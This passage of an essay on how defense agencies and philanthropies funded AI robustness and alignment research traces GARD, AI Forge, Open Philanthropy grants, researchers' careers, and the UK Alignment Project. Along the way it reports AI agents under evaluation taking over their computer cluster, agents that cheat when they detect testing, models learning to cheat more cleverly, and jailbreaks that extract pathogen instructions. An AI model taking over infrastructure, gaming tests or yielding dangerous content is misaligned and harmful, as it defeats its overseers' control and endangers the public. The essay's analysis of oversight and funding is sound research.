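The third paper concerns natural distribution shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why training against attacks can make a classifier rely more on misleading cues such as backgrounds. In a simple linear model, each feature of the input has a weight, and the attacker's power to shift the prediction depends on those weights. If the attacker has a limit ε on the total size of the change, the largest possible shift with two features is

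$$\epsilon\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2}$$

Suppose the first feature is a bird's shape and the second is the background, and each predicts the label about equally well in the training data. If a model puts all its weight on shape (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0), an attacker can shift its output by as much as ε. If the model splits the weight evenly, the attacker can shift it by only about 0.71ε, because the same budget has to be divided between two features. Training against attacks therefore encourages the model to use the background, which makes it more likely to misclassify a waterbird on land.

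The result changes if the limit applies to each feature separately, as it does when no pixel may change by more than ε. The attacker can then push both features to the limit at once, and the largest shift is

$$\epsilon\left(|\theta_1|+|\theta_2|\right)$$

which is ε for both models. Using the background helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the shape does, since the model can then give it a smaller weight.

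Moayeri and colleagues tested this on twenty adversarially trained models, using five sets of images. One set paired birds with the wrong backgrounds. All the models trained with a limit on the total change to an image, and 60% of those trained with a limit per pixel, lost more accuracy on these pairings than ordinary models did. The experiments mostly agree with the linear theory, although it assumes that the bird and the background are separate features, which is not always true of a photograph.

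DARPA had suggested this kind of training as the baseline for GARD. GARD helped pay for research on how such training reduces performance without an attack, which its two main scores did not measure. This suggests that grantees did not simply adopt the program's view of the problem. But DARPA had also asked for theory about the limits of defenses, so it may well have been pleased with the result.

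The researchers acknowledged NSF, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Navy and the Army as well as GARD, so nobody can tell which agency funded which part. They said they wanted models to be safe, reliable and fair in use, and nothing in the paper is military apart from its list of funders.

Soheil Feizi, one of the three, had given a different reason in a paper he co-wrote the year before. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) called adversarial examples a challenge for "security-critical applications" such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. It proposed a defense meant to work against both known and unfamiliar attacks. Both papers appeared while the University of Maryland, where Feizi worked, had a GARD agreement with DARPA. HigherGov reports that DARPA extended the agreement from one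 year to more than four.

The agreement was in force both times, so it cannot explain the change from security to reliability. The papers' subjects are a better explanation, since there is more reason to discuss attackers when introducing a defense against attacks than when introducing a study of backgrounds. The teams were also different, and Feizi may not have written either introduction.

| Paper | Funders and other supporters | Reason the researchers gave |
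|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Open Philanthropy, NSF, DARPA, IARPA, Google, German and Swiss funders | Better tests, leading to more robust models |
| Zou and colleagues | DARPA, Air Force, Army, NSF, Center for AI Safety | Revealing the danger of automated attacks on language models |
| *Boosted CVaR Classification* | GARD | Better results on the examples a model handles worst |
| *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* | GARD, NSF, Adobe, Capital One, JP Morgan | Cheaper guarantees against attacks |
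| Moayeri and colleagues | GARD, NSF, NIST, Navy, Army | Safe, reliable and fair use of models |

A defense or intelligence agency helped to pay for each of the five papers, yet none is presented as a contribution to national defense. Five papers are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they are not a random sample. But they show that defense money does not reliably produce military language. Widder and colleagues could reply that the absence of such language is the "moral wiggle room" they describe.

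### Reasons given in talks and statements

Researchers can speak more freely in a lecture than in a grant application, though they still have an audience to please. Statements with known dates are the most useful, because without a date readers can't tell whether a researcher held a belief before being funded.

Mądry publicly stated the purpose of his research before he received any money from Open Philanthropy. In 2017, he and his colleagues presented their training method as a route to security guarantees. Their paper acknowledged support from NSF, Google and the Sloan Foundation, but not from any defense agency or any philanthropy concerned with advanced AI. Neither security nor AI safety was his original field. According to a March 2020 MIT News profile, he made his name with algorithms for problems about networks of connected points, and took up machine learning after he joined MIT.

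In his lectures, Mądry also gave a reason for the research that was closer to dependable engineering and did not require an attacker. In *Machine Learning*, a set of slides subtitled "A Robustness Perspective", he asked whether machine learning was "truly ready for real-world deployment". He began his answer by pointing out that people use these systems on data unlike the data used to train them. The slides are undated, so they cannot show whether his emphasis changed after a particular grant.

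He later took up broader questions about AI policy, telling a House subcommittee in March 2023 that the government should not leave the future of AI to big technology companies. Open Philanthropy had been supporting his robustness research for some time by then, but ChatGPT had also been public for more than three months, and many people in Washington were asking about AI.

Ludwig Schmidt, who also received a robustness grant, used an example with no obvious attacker in a talk at a workshop on machine learning and security. According to his slides, which are also undated, rotations of less than 30 degrees and small shifts, chosen to do the most damage, cut classifier accuracy from 93% to 8% on one set of small photographs and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A person might see that a picture was tilted but could still tell what was in it. In the slides, Schmidt treats these failures mainly as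 a scientific puzzle about why models that generalize well in the ordinary sense do so badly in the worst case.

Students are a useful comparison because they often have less say than professors in who funds their work. Eric Wong wrote a doctoral thesis on adversarial defenses at Carnegie Mellon, with Kolter as advisor and Mądry and Fredrikson on the committee. Wong (2020) thanked the Air Force, DARPA, the Energy Department, NSF, the Navy, a student fellowship and the engineering company Bosch. *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, Wong's later research statement, gave the aim of the research as reliable systems for "dynamic, real world conditions".

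Three military funders had helped pay for Wong's training, but the statement opens with reliability. Researchers usually write such statements to apply for academic jobs, and a university department is more likely to hire someone to make AI reliable than to defend AI from one country's enemies. So the wording may reflect what Wong believed, or only what would appeal to a hiring committee.

There is clearer evidence that at least one grantee came to endorse Open Philanthropy's concern in public. In May 2023 Dawn Song, whose group had already received the robustness grant, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But hundreds of others signed too, including many who had never received such a grant, and signatories did not have to say when or why they had become worried.

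Kolter has been more guarded. In late 2025 he told the Associated Press that the OpenAI safety committee he leads was concerned with the full range of safety and security problems, not just existential ones. In his account, the three funders' purposes are all parts of one job. He had held his robustness grant years earlier, and by then he was speaking as a director of a company with its own reasons to sound responsible.

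### Where the researchers went

Taking leave from a university to work on catastrophic risk is stronger evidence that a professor cares about safety than a sentence in a paper's introduction, because leave is a real commitment and the sentence takes a minute to write.

Mądry went to OpenAI in 2023 to lead its new Preparedness team. The team's task was to track and reduce catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models, including the risk that they might help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. He held the post for less than a year before OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024.

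Kolter kept his position at Carnegie Mellon when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He soon became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. That role is close to Open Philanthropy's purpose. He, Fredrikson and Zou also founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells protection against them. The company's work is close to ordinary computer security.

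Open Philanthropy wanted to move the field toward concern about advanced AI, and two of its best-known robustness grantees ended up in important safety roles at a leading AI company. The grants may have made little difference to those moves, since Carlini, another prominent robustness researcher, made a similar one apparently without a grant from Open Philanthropy. He left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, a safety-minded company, in 2025, and the 2020 paper on defenses lists only Google as his funder.

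One comparison cannot settle this. Carlini worked closely with grant recipients, so the funder might have influenced him indirectly. He is also an unusually successful researcher whom any AI company would want to hire. A proper study would follow everyone who published on robustness in 2019 and compare those who later received a grant with those who did not.

The rapid progress of language models is a strong rival explanation. In 2019, specialists in adversarial examples mostly broke image classifiers that few people relied on. By 2023, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and companies needed experts who could find the chatbots' weaknesses, a skill robustness researchers already had. The idea that AI might become dangerous had also become much easier to take seriously.

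Zou and colleagues explained their own change of subject in a similar way. They suggested that nobody had built such attacks before because earlier researchers had worked on simpler systems, such as programs that classify text, and that trying to extract dangerous behavior made sense only once powerful language models arrived. They did not mention funding, although researchers rarely do when they explain where an idea came from.

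The timing of the moves fits this explanation well. Open Philanthropy made most of its robustness grants in 2020 and 2021, but Mądry went to OpenAI only after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the grants alone had changed his priorities, he might have turned to catastrophic risk sooner. But OpenAI had no Preparedness team for him to join before 2023, and a grant could have made him readier to accept the job, so the two causes may both have contributed.

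Other grantees did not obviously move toward research on catastrophic risk. David Wagner, a Berkeley security specialist long before the grant, went on to work on defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions to a model). The problem is new, but it was a natural one for a security researcher to study once companies had connected language models to email and the web. Schmidt became known for building very large public collections of training data, which made models more reliable on unfamiliar images and also more capable.

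These two careers are consistent with relabeling, or at least with indifference to the funder's purpose. Wagner could accept money for "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", do good security research with it and keep working on security afterward. Open Philanthropy might still consider the grant a success, because AI agents that obey a stranger's hidden instructions are unlikely to be safe in any sense.

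### What surveys have asked

Interviews and career histories are most informative about famous researchers. Surveys cover many more people, but the questions in the large ones have been about machine learning as a whole rather than adversarial robustness in particular.

Late in 2019, the year DARPA announced GARD, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The respondents had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest and overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. A strong majority wanted the field to prioritize AI safety research more.

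GARD would probably have fallen near the acceptable end of this range, since it was defensive, avoided weapons and let academics publish. But the survey covered researchers' opinions of other people's work on particular military uses, not whether they would take defense money for basic research themselves. A researcher might object to a weapon but accept a grant from the agency that buys it.

In 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals in the United States how they felt about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral. However, the sample was small and consisted mainly of people in industry, who may feel differently from professors.

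Researchers are also divided on catastrophic risk. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most people who received the survey did not answer it, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

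These figures provide a rough baseline for judging Open Philanthropy's grantees. If about two in five machine learning researchers already think a catastrophe is reasonably likely, a funder that chose grantees without asking about their beliefs would still fund many who shared its worry. Finding four or five concerned researchers among Open Philanthropy's twelve main robustness grantees would therefore be no evidence that it chose them for their concern or persuaded them to share it. The survey also came after ChatGPT, so it cannot show what the grantees would have said when Open Philanthropy chose them.

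In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. A grantee could therefore agree with Open Philanthropy that advanced AI might be dangerous without knowing the argument that led it to fund research on image classifiers.

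None of these surveys singled out people with robustness grants, compared the grantees of different funders, or questioned the same researchers before and after an award. If anyone has asked DARPA, NSF and Open Philanthropy grantees such questions directly, the results are not widely known. A useful survey could be small, because GARD had about 15 partners and Open Philanthropy's robustness grants went to fewer than 20 lead researchers. But respondents would now have to remember what they believed in 2019, before language models widely changed opinions of AI.

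## Whether a security purpose can include catastrophic risk

Zico Kolter described security and existential danger as parts of one job. Not everyone who studies AI risk agrees, and the disagreement affects what governments fund. If security means stopping attackers, a defense agency has little reason to fund research on AI systems that go wrong when nobody is attacking them. An agency that also counts systems escaping their operators' control as a security problem can fund much of the research that interested Open Philanthropy, without sharing its fear of catastrophe. DARPA and NSF roughly took this broader view when they launched AI Forge in June 2026.

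### What makes something a security problem

On a narrow view, a security problem requires an adversary who is trying to defeat a defense. A misaligned system has no such person behind it, because its developers wanted it to work properly and failed. The remedies also differ, since a bank buys a safe because it can't change what burglars want, while an AI developer produces a system's goals through training and so would naturally respond to bad goals by training better ones. If this view is right, misalignment is an engineering failure, and a security agency that takes it on will spend too much on defenses.

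Funders have drawn similar lines, DARPA in GARD and Open Philanthropy in its 2025 call.

One argument for a broader view is that attackers are dangerous because they search for weaknesses and adapt when a defense works, and a capable AI system could do both while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Security staff already guard against employees who steal secrets for their own reasons, and defenses such as locks work the same way whoever the intruder is. Another argument is that a threat can be a security matter because of the harm it could do, even if nobody intends it. Governments often treat pandemics as a matter of national security, so they could treat the loss of control over a powerful AI system the same way.

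The argument from high stakes is too broad. It would also apply to an asteroid that could destroy a country, though deflecting one isn't a job for counterintelligence officers. The comparison with attackers is more convincing, but it applies only to systems capable enough to look for a way around their controls. Software managing a power grid could make the grid collapse by pursuing the wrong measure of efficiency, without trying to evade any controls.

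Neither side disputes that someone might use powerful AI to cause a catastrophe, or that stopping them is a security problem, but they disagree about loss of control.

### A stolen model, a jailbroken model and a misaligned one

A security program can miss a catastrophic risk that is a security problem on either view. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the parameters of a model that can help design a pathogen. Robustness research would do little to prevent the harm, because the thieves could retrain their copy to drop its safety rules, however well the original resisted hostile prompts. DARPA left data theft and ordinary cybersecurity out of GARD, and none of the first 15 research challenges in AI Forge is mainly about preventing model theft.

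Now suppose the model stays on its developer's computers, but a customer finds a prompt that makes it explain how to build the pathogen. Zou and colleagues had shown that a program could find such prompts for ordinary chatbots. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, distinguished misusing a working system from attacking a system to break it, but this customer must break the system to misuse it. A defense against jailbreaks therefore serves both security and the prevention of catastrophe, provided the model can provide information dangerous enough to be worth protecting.

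The case of a misaligned model is harder to classify, and a real incident came close to it. In what became known as the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. Two important steps were missing, as the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

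The operator of such a cluster has suffered an intrusion and needs to find out how the agents got in, cut off their access and check what they changed. None of this requires knowing the agents' goals, and the broader view of security fits this part of the response well. But nobody can arrest the agents, and there is no government behind them to threaten. The developer has to find out why training produced this behavior and how to change it. Christiano warned that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is reliable yet.

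Security methods therefore apply to a misaligned model once it behaves like an intruder, but they don't explain why it has the wrong goals. A security agency could still fund research on that question if it sees the question as part of its mission. AI Forge is the best evidence of how DARPA understands its mission.

### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

AI Forge began as one recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and lead a program to advance interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. According to the plan, even experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict and the model hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

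CAISI was originally the US AI Safety Institute. The administration renamed it in 2025, and its consortium of outside organizations also dropped "Safety" from its name in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The research subjects in the plan, however, were similar to those Open Philanthropy had funded.

People outside government had already proposed such research in terms other than safety. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), published a month before the plan, called for work on unexpected AI behavior and on a world with many advanced agents. It justified this work partly as a way to secure the global adoption of American AI.

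Policy groups that work on the risks of advanced AI welcomed the recommendation. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, called it "great to see" and asked for more work on neglected subjects, such as how AI agents interact. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the plan's proposals on interpretability would probably help secure the most advanced AI. ARI, an advocacy group, described the opacity of AI models as a serious national security risk. A commentary in Insurance Journal (2025) objected that the plan did not address how much worse this opacity might become with superintelligence.

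DARPA prepared the program at a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. Universities lead the research, the companies contribute models and computing power, and the agencies supply the problems. In the slides *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), DARPA program manager Matthew Marge said the market would not solve these problems by itself. Draper had said much the same about defenses against adversarial examples.

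### Misalignment as an obstacle to the mission

DARPA's guide for applicants is much more explicit about misalignment than Open Philanthropy's pages about its robustness grants were. In DARPA's *AI Forge*, the agency attributes many AI failures to one of two causes:

- **Goal misspecification:** the training objective does not capture what people wanted.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the model learns something that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation.

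A rescue drone could fail in the second way if everyone it had to find in training wore an orange life jacket. It might learn to look for orange objects and fly past a drowning person in a blue shirt. The training objective of reaching people in danger was correct, but the drone learned a different goal that earned the same score in training.

DARPA also tells applicants to assume that an AI agent may not be trustworthy, because its goals may have diverged from its operator's intent. It discusses AI scientists that show "rogue behavior" and capable agents that cheat when they realize they are being tested. It asks for ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, which the Alignment Research Center, led by Christiano, had been studying for its own reasons.

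An alignment researcher would recognize all of these problems, but DARPA gives a military reason to solve them. The armed forces need AI that can work in life-or-death situations, sometimes faster than people can supervise it, and companies neglect this need because meeting it brings no quick profit. DARPA wants "American AI dominance" to rest on systems that are secure and reliable as well as capable. It also wants to lay the groundwork for human control over more capable future systems. It does not mention human extinction or an AI takeover.

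DARPA classified misalignment as an AI control problem and kept a narrower definition for adversarial robustness, which concerns attacks by "a thinking adversary". That adversary can be another AI system that probes for weaknesses thousands of times a second. So DARPA still defines robustness by the presence of an attacker, but no longer defines the whole national security problem that way. In 2019 it funded work on deception and on dependable autonomy through separate programs, whereas AI Forge combines similar concerns under one stated purpose.

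The combined purpose still does not cover a catastrophe that the person giving the orders intends. DARPA defines AI control as a set of techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". These techniques would help with a misaligned model, but not with a malicious user. If thieves steal a perfectly obedient system, it is more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses. Preventing catastrophe therefore also requires limits on who can give orders and on which orders a system will obey.

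The military reason and the catastrophic one could also lead to different decisions when the safest choice is not to use a system. One AI Forge challenge concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while it is in use. An enemy could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it bad data. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to reduce the risks. NSF and DARPA also expect the program's research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, whereas Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now.

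Faster adoption can cancel out an improvement in safety. If an agency uses *n* systems and each has a probability *p* of failing disastrously in a given year, it should expect

$$n \times p$$

such failures a year. With 100 systems and a 2% chance of failure, that is two a year. If research halves the chance to 1% but persuades the agency to use 300 systems, the expected number rises to three. The calculation comes out differently if the agency would have bought 300 systems anyway. In that case the research reduces the expected number of failures from six to three.

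NSF's stated purpose has changed more than DARPA's. For SLES, NSF emphasized users' safety and excluded projects that made systems safer mainly by making them perform better. When AI Forge began, Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF official responsible for technology partnerships, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" to benefit national security and, ultimately, all Americans.

### AI Forge since the summer

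Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information in June. By late August the AI Forge program had 129 member institutions and no active projects, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform. The first round of applications had closed by then, but no awards appear to have become public by late November.

The members include six of the eight American universities where Open Philanthropy is known to have funded robustness research: MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Southern California, UC Santa Cruz and Arizona State. The other two, Stanford and the University of Washington, were not on the August list. Membership does not show that the same professors applied. Each university could submit only one short proposal per round, so a professor who wanted to study misalignment had to compete with colleagues before DARPA saw the idea.

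Projects last 12 months, and the first round limited each one to $1.5 million, not counting computing power. In October the Pentagon put AI Forge's funding at $40 million when it described a new agreement with NSF, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. The Pentagon did not say how many years this covered. If all the money went to projects at the limit, it would pay for 26.

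The rules for applicants partly reflect the concern with national advantage. Only US universities and military academies can apply, project leaders must be citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign participants need approval. But DARPA also wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, which would let a rival country use them too. Open release makes sense if DARPA mainly wants everyone to build more reliable AI, or if it thinks American agencies will make better use of the results than anyone else, but it is harder to explain if the aim is to keep an advantage secret.

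DARPA planned to revise the research challenges every six months. By late November, GovSignals listed a fourth research area and nine second-round challenges in place of the original 15.

| Research area | Challenges, first round | Challenges, second round | Aim in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 | Detect failures early and find their causes |
| AI control | 5 | 3 | Keep authority over agents as missions change and AI becomes more capable |
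| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 | Keep a mission going while adversaries adapt, and recover after a breach |
| AI assurance | none | 2 | Check results that exceed human expertise, and justify continued trust in a system |

Control now has more challenges than any other area. One concerns AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own, which were also central to Open Philanthropy's fear that AI might speed up its own progress. But the aims still refer to missions throughout. DARPA has moved closer to Open Philanthropy's list of problems without adopting its reason for concern.

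GovSignals' page also gives CAISI a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, an executive order of September 29, 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as the federal term for AI in general. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Alignment researchers use it for systems far more capable than people, but its use in a federal document no longer shows that the writers meant such systems.

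The new task force on the subject is better evidence of what officials now count as security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). By listing model control alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity, officials were using something close to the broader idea of security, though they may have meant only that companies should answer for what their models do.

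### A security institute that funds alignment

Britain made a similar name change, with less effect on the research. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

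The government's examples all involved human wrongdoers, but the institute remained interested in misalignment. Five months later it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human control. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute announced the first 60 awards and new money that brought the total to £27 million.

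This description of alignment overlaps with DARPA's definition of AI control, but the institute states its purpose differently. It warns that methods that work for today's models may fail for more capable ones, and it describes one project as groundwork for "aligning superintelligent systems". It doesn't justify the work by citing enemies or national dominance, and it doesn't mention catastrophe in the announcement. Its main stated reason is that people need to be able to trust powerful AI before they can benefit from it.

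The Alignment Project also provides a partial test of whether NSF needed to word the SLES call so cautiously. It named its concern and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners came from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying which rules and incentives would make AI systems behave as intended, while Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

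Open wording evidently did not keep outsiders away in 2025. But far more people took advanced AI seriously then than in 2023, so the same wording might have attracted fewer applicants to SLES.

The institute also had more chances to pass its purpose on to researchers. It chose 101 proposals for a second stage and helped those applicants improve their "theory of change", an account of how their research would lead to the result they wanted. An economist applying to the Alignment Project had to explain how a theory of incentives would help to align AI, while an applicant to SLES could simply describe a safe robot. This requirement could draw in researchers who had never thought about alignment, or it could just teach them to write convincingly about it.

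The British state shares this purpose with the project's other backers, which include Canadian and Australian government bodies, philanthropies, and companies that build advanced AI, such as Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The project shows that an institute with "Security" in its name can openly fund alignment, but it does not show that a concern with security would have led the institute to do so without these partners.

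### Arguments over military money

One of the British awards went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI. LawZero is developing an AI system meant to be safe by design, partly by training the component that checks hypotheses to have as little agency as possible. Its participation suggests that at least one group with strong views about catastrophic risk was not put off by the word "Security".

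Pentagon money has caused more disagreement. In early 2026 the company AE Studio invited alignment researchers to propose risky ideas for a small DARPA-funded project. It planned to choose six and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. The company argued that the Pentagon has the money to solve alignment and a strong reason to do so, because the armed forces cannot use systems that pursue hidden objectives or behave unpredictably in new conditions. It hoped good results would lead to much larger government funding.

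One opponent replied online that militaries are the worst possible actors when it comes to misuse, and that an AI system aligned with a military's wishes could be dangerous by design. On this view, technical success would increase the danger, as it would if thieves controlled the obedient system. The opponent wanted AI to have firm moral principles, such as respect for peace and the law, as well as obedience.

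A defender answered that the Pentagon would build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers helped, and that without them it would build worse ones. That is a good argument against refusing only to avoid complicity. But it holds only if better alignment would not lead the Pentagon to use AI more widely or for more dangerous tasks, and DARPA and NSF expect their own AI Forge research to lead to such use. The defender also pointed out that the project was basic research, although Widder and colleagues see that label as one of the ways the military draws researchers in.

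The choice also depends on what other money is available. A researcher who can get a British grant gives up little by refusing one from DARPA. But the Alignment Project funded fewer than one in 13 of its first applicants, so many researchers who share its purpose will need other funders.

Another participant asked whether the people in charge wanted more reliable versions of current language models or a way to align superhuman systems that would go on to build their successors. A researcher could meet the first goal without making progress on the second. AE Studio answered that it was evaluating the proposals itself and wanted many different kinds of ideas, which did not settle what DARPA would want from a larger program.
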